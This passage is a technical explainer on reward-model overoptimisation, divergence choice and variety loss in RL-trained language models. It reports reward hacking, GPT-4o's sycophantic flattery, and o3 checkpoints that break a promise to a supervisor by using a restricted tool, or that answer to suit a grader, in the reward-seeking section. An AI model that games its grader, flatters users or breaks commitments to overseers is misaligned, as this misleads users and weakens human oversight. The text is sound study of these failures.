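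Probability is a poor guide to acceptability for stories and conversation, where the most likely text is often repetitive, and for questions with a widely believed wrong answer. It is also a weak guide in areas where the model has seen little data, although MBR can still remove isolated errors there. Many uses are less clear-cut, but a developer can run a small test before sharpening. For each of a few hundred prompts, they can sample several outputs, mark the acceptable ones, and check whether those have a higher log-probability than the rest.

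## What happens when the score is wrong

A reward model trained on human comparisons can correct some faults of model probability, such as high scores for empty replies, which people rarely prefer. But the reward model also makes errors, and a search for the highest score tends to pick replies that it overrates.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores each output as its true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The table shows what best-of-N returns on average.

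| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Winner's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The errors average zero across all outputs, but they make up half of the winner's score. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, they would make up four fifths of that score, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs would have a true quality of only 1.45. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

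Extra draws still help in this example, though less than the score suggests. They lower quality only if the highest scores are especially unreliable. Suppose a reward model gives the four replies scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. All are correct except the score for reply D, which has a true quality of 0.

| N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.19 |
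| 16 | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.96 | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at six draws. After that, extra draws mostly replace C with D, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true quality during optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treating its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy,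 using either best-of-N or PPO, and measured how the gold reward changed.

It rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised generator to the original model. The curves that fitted the gold reward were

Best-of-N: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The values of a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

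Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula was not tested this way, and it can't be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

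Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, as the first example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge among 10 draws, a sentence about a tornado among 100 to 1,000, and a pothole among 30,000. The gold model rated the tornado sentence far below the sponge, but it rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, which is the correct answer. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two reward models, and the gap between a reward model and people's judgments could be larger.

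Overoptimisation can still occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The curve that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results well when GPT-4's judgements were used to measure quality.

### How much optimisation the data can support

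Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence from the reference model, σ the standard deviation of true rewards, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

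σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Moving further from the reference model therefore can't raise this limit once K exceeds the logarithm. A K of 10 requires about 11,000 relevant comparisons (pM), and doubling the data adds at most 0.69 to the useful K. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results when Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

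The theorem explains the initial rise and the ceiling, but not the fall, because it only sets an upper limit on how good the result can be. It also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between responses, which can make them better than the theorem's limit on familiar outputs and systematically wrong on unfamiliar ones.

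### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. Quality can rise and then fall, but the theorem also allows it to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, even though they call reward hacking inevitable. A developer who has found a peak therefore need not look for another. Finding the peak requires a better measure of quality for at least a sample of outputs, such as a slower and more expensive judge.

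They also tested soft best-of-N, which does not always take the highest score. Quality peaks where the covariance between true quality and score among the selected outputs reaches zero. Sharpening by model probability stops helping under the same condition. In one test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more draws, the best soft setting gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, but choosing that setting required knowing the true rewards.

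*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used best-of-N to choose a robot's actions. As N grew, the method increasingly selected actions with overestimated scores. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error.

### A stronger penalty than KL

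*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model can look accurate and still fail under best-of-N. Developers usually measure its average squared error, ε², on outputs from the reference model. A large error on an output with a probability of one in 10,000 hardly changes this average, but tens of thousands of draws will probably include that output. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best achievable quality has one part that shrinks as 1/N and another that can grow as ε√N. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), while a better method can reduce it to about ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

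Their better method replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, half the average of (g(y)/p_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's outputs. The best generator is then

g(y) = p_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table applies both penalties to the four replies, with the same mistaken score for D.

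| β | D's share, KL | True quality, KL | D's share, chi-squared | True quality, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The same β has a different effect under each penalty, so comparing the best result for each is fairer. The KL penalty gives a quality of at most 0.89 at any β, while chi-squared gives 1.20 for any β from 0.25 to 0.75. Chi-squared does better here because D is both rare and overrated. If D's quality matched its score of 3, the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1 would give an average quality of 2.63, compared with 3.00 for KL.

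The chi-squared target is also easier to sample from. Huang and colleagues draw one batch of outputs to estimate λ, then use rejection sampling, which takes roughly r_max/β draws, where r_max is the highest possible reward. Sampling from the tilted target can take as many as exp(r_max/β) draws.

They compared this method with best-of-N at 8,192 draws, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided model on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder competition problems).

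| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest benefit is in the first row, where the chi-squared method prevents a poor reward model from doing harm. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each test but did not tune N, so a well-chosen N might have narrowed the gap.

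*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar rise and fall for best-of-N on GSM8K. Its own method, which also treats uncertain scores pessimistically, kept improving in accuracy as N grew. The paper warns that an overly cautious method can reject better answers merely because they are slightly unusual.

### Light and heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A power law, such as a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

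The difference matters because making a very rare event somewhat less rare adds little to the KL divergence. Raising an event's probability from q to a much larger but still small α adds about α ln(α/q) − α. The table compares 1/x³ errors with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

| Errors | Change in the generator | Increase in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Errors above 100 go from 1 in a million outputs to 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
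| Power law | Errors above 10,000 go from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| Normal | The average error rises by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Normal | The average error rises by 15 | 15 | 113 |

With the power law, ten times the reward requires a quarter of the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever errors are heavy-tailed, some generator can achieve arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all of its outputs are the same as the reference model's, so it is no more useful than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

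The result is much better if true quality and the error are independent and both light-tailed. If quality also has no upper limit, the true quality of the best generator grows without limit as β shrinks. In the normal example at the start of this section, a β of 0.5 raises the average score by 4, of which 2 is a gain in true quality and 2 is error.

This guarantee requires errors to be independent of quality. Suppose only outputs of middling quality are scored with error. If the errors are larger than the differences in quality, almost all the highest scores will belong to overrated middling outputs. Kwa and colleagues give such an example with normally distributed errors, in which average quality returns to its level before selection as outputs are selected for ever higher scores.

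Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On ordinary model-written text, the rewards from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked approximately normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the text was extremely improbable. Returning it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model and add only 0.02 to the average reward. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain why these reward models can be over-optimised, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the reason is that the models' errors are not independent of the text's quality. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and rewards for longer tasks could have heavier tails.

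A developer can limit how far the generator moves from the reference model by increasing β. At a KL of 0.02, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no event's probability changes by more than 0.1, so average quality can't collapse unless it depends on very rare outputs. But as the table shows, the same KL allows an output's probability to rise from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, so the penalty gives little protection if that output could cause serious harm.

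A KL penalty is also weak against common errors. Always returning the popular error A gives a KL of only 0.69, compared with 3.00 for always returning D, so the penalty does little to prevent A if the reward model overrates it. Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, but it does not fix the problem with D, whose mistaken score is only 3.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

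OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

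OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Automated evaluations looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

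Unlike in the gold-reward experiment, OpenAI changed the score itself in this case, and its account does not show whether less optimisation would have avoided the problem. The case does show the danger of testing a model with a measure that resembles the training signal. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings and on users' immediate preferences. If people tend to reward flattery, flattery will improve both the training score and the trial results. The expert testers' judgement was useful because it did not depend on those ratings.

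### Models that side with the grader

Optimisation can exploit errors in the score without the model knowing how it is scored. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

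One test changes what a model believes about its grader. Two copies of the model train on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows how much each belief affects it. The model is less likely to dismiss the claims or treat them as a test when they appear in training documents than when they appear in the prompt.

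They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the work without that tool.

| Version | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
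| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could do very well on an evaluation that visibly rewards honesty. As training continued, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers on coding style. Their response to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

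In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

These results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often a released model would break a promise. Still, the test is good evidence of a cause, because the two copies differ only in what the documents taught them. Any penalty for moving away from a reference model may fail to distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-intentioned one, because it compares outputs on training prompts, where the two may write the same things.

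### Faithful copies of flawed targets

Sampling from a distribution does not search for the highest score, but it reproduces the distribution's errors. The reference model returns A, a popular error, half of the time, and a perfect copy of it will too.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that some falsehoods are to be expected even when the training text contains none. It considers arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such statements in the training text appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 20% of such statements in new text of the same kind will be facts absent from the training text.

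Here, a model is calibrated if statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen facts, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The exact bound subtracts a term for imperfect calibration and two other terms that are usually small.

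The argument does not apply to facts that appear many times, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala say that falsehoods are not inevitable, since further training can reduce them, although it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Sampling exactly from the true distribution would produce no falsehoods, because the ideal training text has none. They arise because the model has to estimate that distribution from limited data.

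*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It then argues that maximising a score makes the problem persist, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. So a model can first learn to invent facts by matching a distribution, and then keep inventing them because the score rewards guessing.

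### Comparing the two failures

A bad score affects the two approaches differently, as the four replies show. In the first row of the table, D wrongly passes the yes/no check and wrongly gets the highest graded score. In the second row, the same error occurs with A instead of D.

| Mistake | Bad replies, reference model | Bad replies, filtered target | Bad replies, best-of-64 with graded scores |
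|---|---|---|---|
| D approved and ranked first | 55% | 10% | 96% |
| A approved and ranked first | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Filtering can multiply a reply's probability by at most 1/Z, where Z is the fraction of outputs that pass, so a rare mistake stays fairly rare if most outputs pass. Best-of-N has no such limit, and with enough draws it returns the overrated reply almost every time. On hard problems Z is small, so the filter loses most of its advantage, and most of the outputs that pass can be wrong, as with the imperfect verifier described earlier.

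The two failures also need different tests. Over-optimisation changes with the amount of search, so a developer can detect it by raising N and checking the top-scoring outputs against an independent measure. A flaw in the target appears at the same rate however many outputs the developer draws, but repeated samples can reveal an invented fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so a careful user would have reason to distrust all of them. A maximiser would give the same wrong date every time. Repeated sampling helps less with a popular error like reply A, because the samples tend to contain the same error.

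## Whether the choice of divergence decides how much variety survives

A generator that matches its target distribution has the target's variety, whichever divergence the training minimised. In practice, training stops short of the target, and the choice of divergence may then affect which acceptable outputs the generator keeps. This question became pressing when researchers found that reward training raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt but can reduce the number of problems it solves with hundreds of attempts at each.

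### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training with checkable answers. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. The trained models did better at pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

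Both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With seven attempts at each problem, the base model's average solve rate is slightly higher than the trained model's. With 256, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

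A generator that fully achieved either maximising or sampling would solve every problem the base model can ever solve, so this loss must come from incomplete training, or from training on some problems that changes the answers to others. Pass@256 therefore measures variety only indirectly. A model that keeps several approaches to familiar problems is presumably more likely to have one that works on an unfamiliar problem.

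Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. That may be true of the models they tested, but those models had at most 32 billion parameters and used particular training recipes, so the result is weak evidence about reward training in general.

### Replies to the finding

Some critics doubt that pass@k measures reasoning at all when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 1%, one at 10% and none at 50%, while the trained model covers one at all three levels.

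*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By ordinary pass@k, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as in the original study. Many of the base model's successes had flawed reasoning and failed the stricter count, while the trained model still scored highly. But on Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

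To check whether rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them by hand. On the hardest school problems it solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were five of six and four of six, a sample too small to settle much. Lean proofs provide better evidence because a lucky final answer does not count. Kruszewski and colleagues report that the base model overtakes a GRPO-trained one there too, at about 16 attempts.

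Others accept the decline but attribute it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model samples most.

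They trained mostly on such problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct solutions to reinforce, these updates must have worked by making the sampled failures less likely.

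The argument slightly overstates how little room is left. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% still produces a correct sample in about 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But the results are good evidence that a model can gain and lose coverage at the same time. Chen and colleagues also saw some problems that the base model had failed 256 times become solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a success rate of one in 500 fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

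According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the damage occurs on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the correct one. If the correct approach has a probability of 2%, a group of 16 samples misses it 72% of the time. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the wider debate unresolved. It suggests that reward training mostly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability.

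None of these explanations involves forward or reverse KL. To find out whether the divergence also matters, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the target fixed.

### One gradient for many divergences

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, made such experiments possible. An f-divergence measures the distance between generator and target with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0:

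D_f(g ‖ q*) = Σ q*(y) f(g(y) / q*(y))

An extra term covers outputs to which the target gives no probability. Choosing f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL and f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL. When the parameters change, each term in the sum changes by f′(g/q*) ∇g. Since ∇g = g ∇ ln g, the gradient is

∇D_f(g ‖ q*) = Σ g(y) f′(g(y) / q*(y)) ∇ ln g(y)

This is the REINFORCE gradient with −f′ in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call −f′ a pseudo-reward because it depends on the generator and changes during training. Their method, f-DPG, samples from the generator, estimates Z as the earlier distributional policy gradient does, and leaves the choice of f open. It is equivalent to the distributional policy gradient under forward KL, and to reward training with a KL penalty under reverse KL to a tilted target.

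The table uses four choices of f to compare the filtered target with the drifted generator from earlier sections, which returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.08 and 0.02. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jensen–Shannon (JS) is a symmetric divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

| Reply | Target ÷ generator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | JS |
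|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.5 | −0.13 |
| C | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.32 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| D | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 1.10 |

(The reverse-KL column omits a constant that has no effect on the average gradient.)

Under forward KL, D's reward is 4.25 higher than B's, while B's is only 0.75 higher than that of the unacceptable A. Training therefore does more to recover missing replies than to remove bad ones. Training also becomes noisy when a good reply is very rare. At a probability of one in a thousand, D would again have a weight of 100, compared with 4.6 under reverse KL and 3.9 under JS.

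Reverse KL has the opposite weakness, because its penalties have no upper limit. A softmax model always gives A some probability and the filtered target gives it none, so the penalty is infinite. Experiments with exact reverse KL therefore have to use a tilted target. The JS penalty on an output never exceeds 0.69, and its reward for rare outputs grows only logarithmically. Total variation depends only on the sign of the error, which makes it noisy near the target, where tiny differences flip the sign.

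### Results on GPT-2

Go and colleagues tried these divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The models are tiny by current standards, but their size allowed many comparisons against known targets.

In one task, the reward was the log of a classifier's estimated probability that a text was positive, and β was 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest reverse KL, but it did badly on the other three divergences and its output had low entropy. The other methods reduced all four divergences, and JS did best overall.

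Training on forward KL gave the worst results when texts had to include a given word, such as "amazing", which appears in about one GPT-2 text in a thousand, or "Wikileaks", which appears in about one in 125,000. It even led to a higher forward KL than training on other divergences did. Noisy pseudo-rewards are the likely cause. A developer who wants a low forward KL may therefore do better by training on another divergence.

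Reverse KL gave the best results on biographies that had to be half about women and all about science, though with lower entropy. Total variation did poorly in a task where the original model was already close to the target. The ranking of methods on the sentiment task stayed about the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In the word tasks, reverse KL lowered the entropy, but Go and colleagues found no significant difference in how varied the sentences were, so low entropy was an imperfect guide to variety.

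All of these models might have been unable to represent their targets. To rule that out, Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it back towards the original GPT-2. The two have the same architecture, so the model could certainly represent the target. With reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early on, then recovered, and the model converged to the target. With forward KL, the model still made slow progress and even moved away from the target in total variation.

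Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain the noise under forward KL or the early narrowing under reverse KL. It may explain why the narrowing sometimes lasts, but in those cases training might also have stopped before variety recovered. The test also favoured recovery, because the original GPT-2 gives every text some probability and the two models started fairly close together.

### The Lean experiment

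Kruszewski and colleagues carried the method over to mathematical proofs. Their version, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with a single dial:

D_α(g ‖ q*) = [1 − Σ g(y)^α q*(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Apart from a constant factor, the pseudo-reward is

(q*(y) / g(y))^(1−α) − 1

The program caps this at 10 to limit noise. Without the cap, training was unstable at α of about 0.5 or less.

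For the filtered target, the divergence splits neatly into two parts. Let s be the share of acceptable outputs, and let g_ok be the generator's distribution over them, rescaled to sum to one. Then

D_α(g ‖ q*) = (1 − s^α) / [α(1 − α)] + s^α D_α(g_ok ‖ q*)

The first part penalises unacceptable outputs, and the second penalises the wrong mixture of acceptable ones. For the drifted generator, with s = 0.9, the two parts are as follows.

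| α | Unacceptable outputs | Wrong mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.19 |

At α = 0, these are the same two terms as for rejection sampling with a trained proposal. At α = 0.999, the penalty for unacceptable outputs is over 500 times as large as the other term, so in practice training just maximises the share of acceptable outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the gradient there approaches that of plain REINFORCE.

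They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on Lean code. They used 10,000 solvable Lean problems and held out 200 of them for testing. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 proofs, four per problem, and they estimated Z from each problem's four proofs. Estimating Z beforehand from 128 samples gave no clear advantage.

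The table shows results on the held-out problems. The last column measures variety as the entropy of the premises, which are the earlier theorems that the proofs cite. The GRPO runs do not divide by the standard deviation, and the first of them has no KL penalty.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
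| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increases pass@1 by almost ten points and lowers pass@256 by seven. Both GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but some hard problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times.

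The trade-off is clear, but the smaller differences between settings are not. Each held-out problem is worth half a point, so α = 0.25 beats the base model by four problems at pass@256. The model solves nine fewer problems at α = 0.97 than at 0.96, then four more at 0.98 than at 0.97, which suggests that luck accounts for several problems in any single run. The best compromise may be around α = 0.96, which solved ten more problems than GRPO with nearly the same single-attempt accuracy. All the evidence comes from one base model and one kind of task.

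### Two meanings of variety

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence causes the loss of variety and that the filtered target is sound. In an earlier analysis, GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target. They argue that a flexible enough model reaches its target under either direction of KL, and that the usual targets themselves have too little variety. Go and colleagues agree that such a model reaches its target under either direction, since every divergence they study is zero only when the model matches the target.

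Part of the disagreement is about what variety means. Kruszewski and colleagues call a generator diverse if it keeps the base model's proportions among correct outputs, so producing B, C and D in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 would be a complete success. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good output to be equally likely, so they would say the same generator has inherited a bias towards B. If only D works, ten attempts succeed 65% of the time with the base model's proportions and 98% of the time with equal weights. But equal weights on whole texts also give more weight to garbled strings that pass the check, as the earlier example of a thousand such strings showed.

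They also consider different rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that changing the divergence won't help when the reward is graded and β is small, because the tilted target is then nearly a single output and a better fit means less variety. In the Lean experiment, however, the reward is yes/no and the α-DPG runs share one target, so the target can't explain why their pass@256 varies from 81.5% to 88.5%.

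The GRPO run with β = 0.1 suggests that reverse KL is not the cause of the lost variety. It has a reverse-KL objective and solved only three fewer problems than the run with α = 0.25. FlowRL, whose loss follows the reverse-KL gradient when its samples are fresh, also scored higher for variety than GRPO.

A simpler explanation is how strongly each training signal pulls the generator towards the right mixture. For the same drifted generator, the next table shows how much more each signal rewards B than the unacceptable A, and how much more it rewards the neglected D than the overused B.

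| Training signal | B over A | D over B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reward, no penalty | 1.00 | 0 |
| Yes/no reward, β = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Yes/no reward, β = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 0.81 | 2.54 |
| Forward KL | 0.75 | 4.25 |

The figures match because, when α is close to 1, the pseudo-reward of a correct output is approximately (1 − α) ln(q*/g), which is the same as the contribution of a KL penalty with β = 1 − α, apart from a constant. Lowering α from 0.999 to 0.9 therefore works much like raising β from 0.001 to 0.1. In the Lean results, the runs with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 solved almost the same number of problems. The α-DPG run had higher pass@1, perhaps because the KL penalty also protects incorrect outputs, as the smaller gap between B and A shows.

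On this reading, variety disappears when little opposes the feedback loop that favours frequent solutions. The divergence matters because it affects how strongly the loop is opposed, which a developer can also adjust in other ways. This explanation fits the table but is unproven, because nobody has tested the full set of α and β values side by side.

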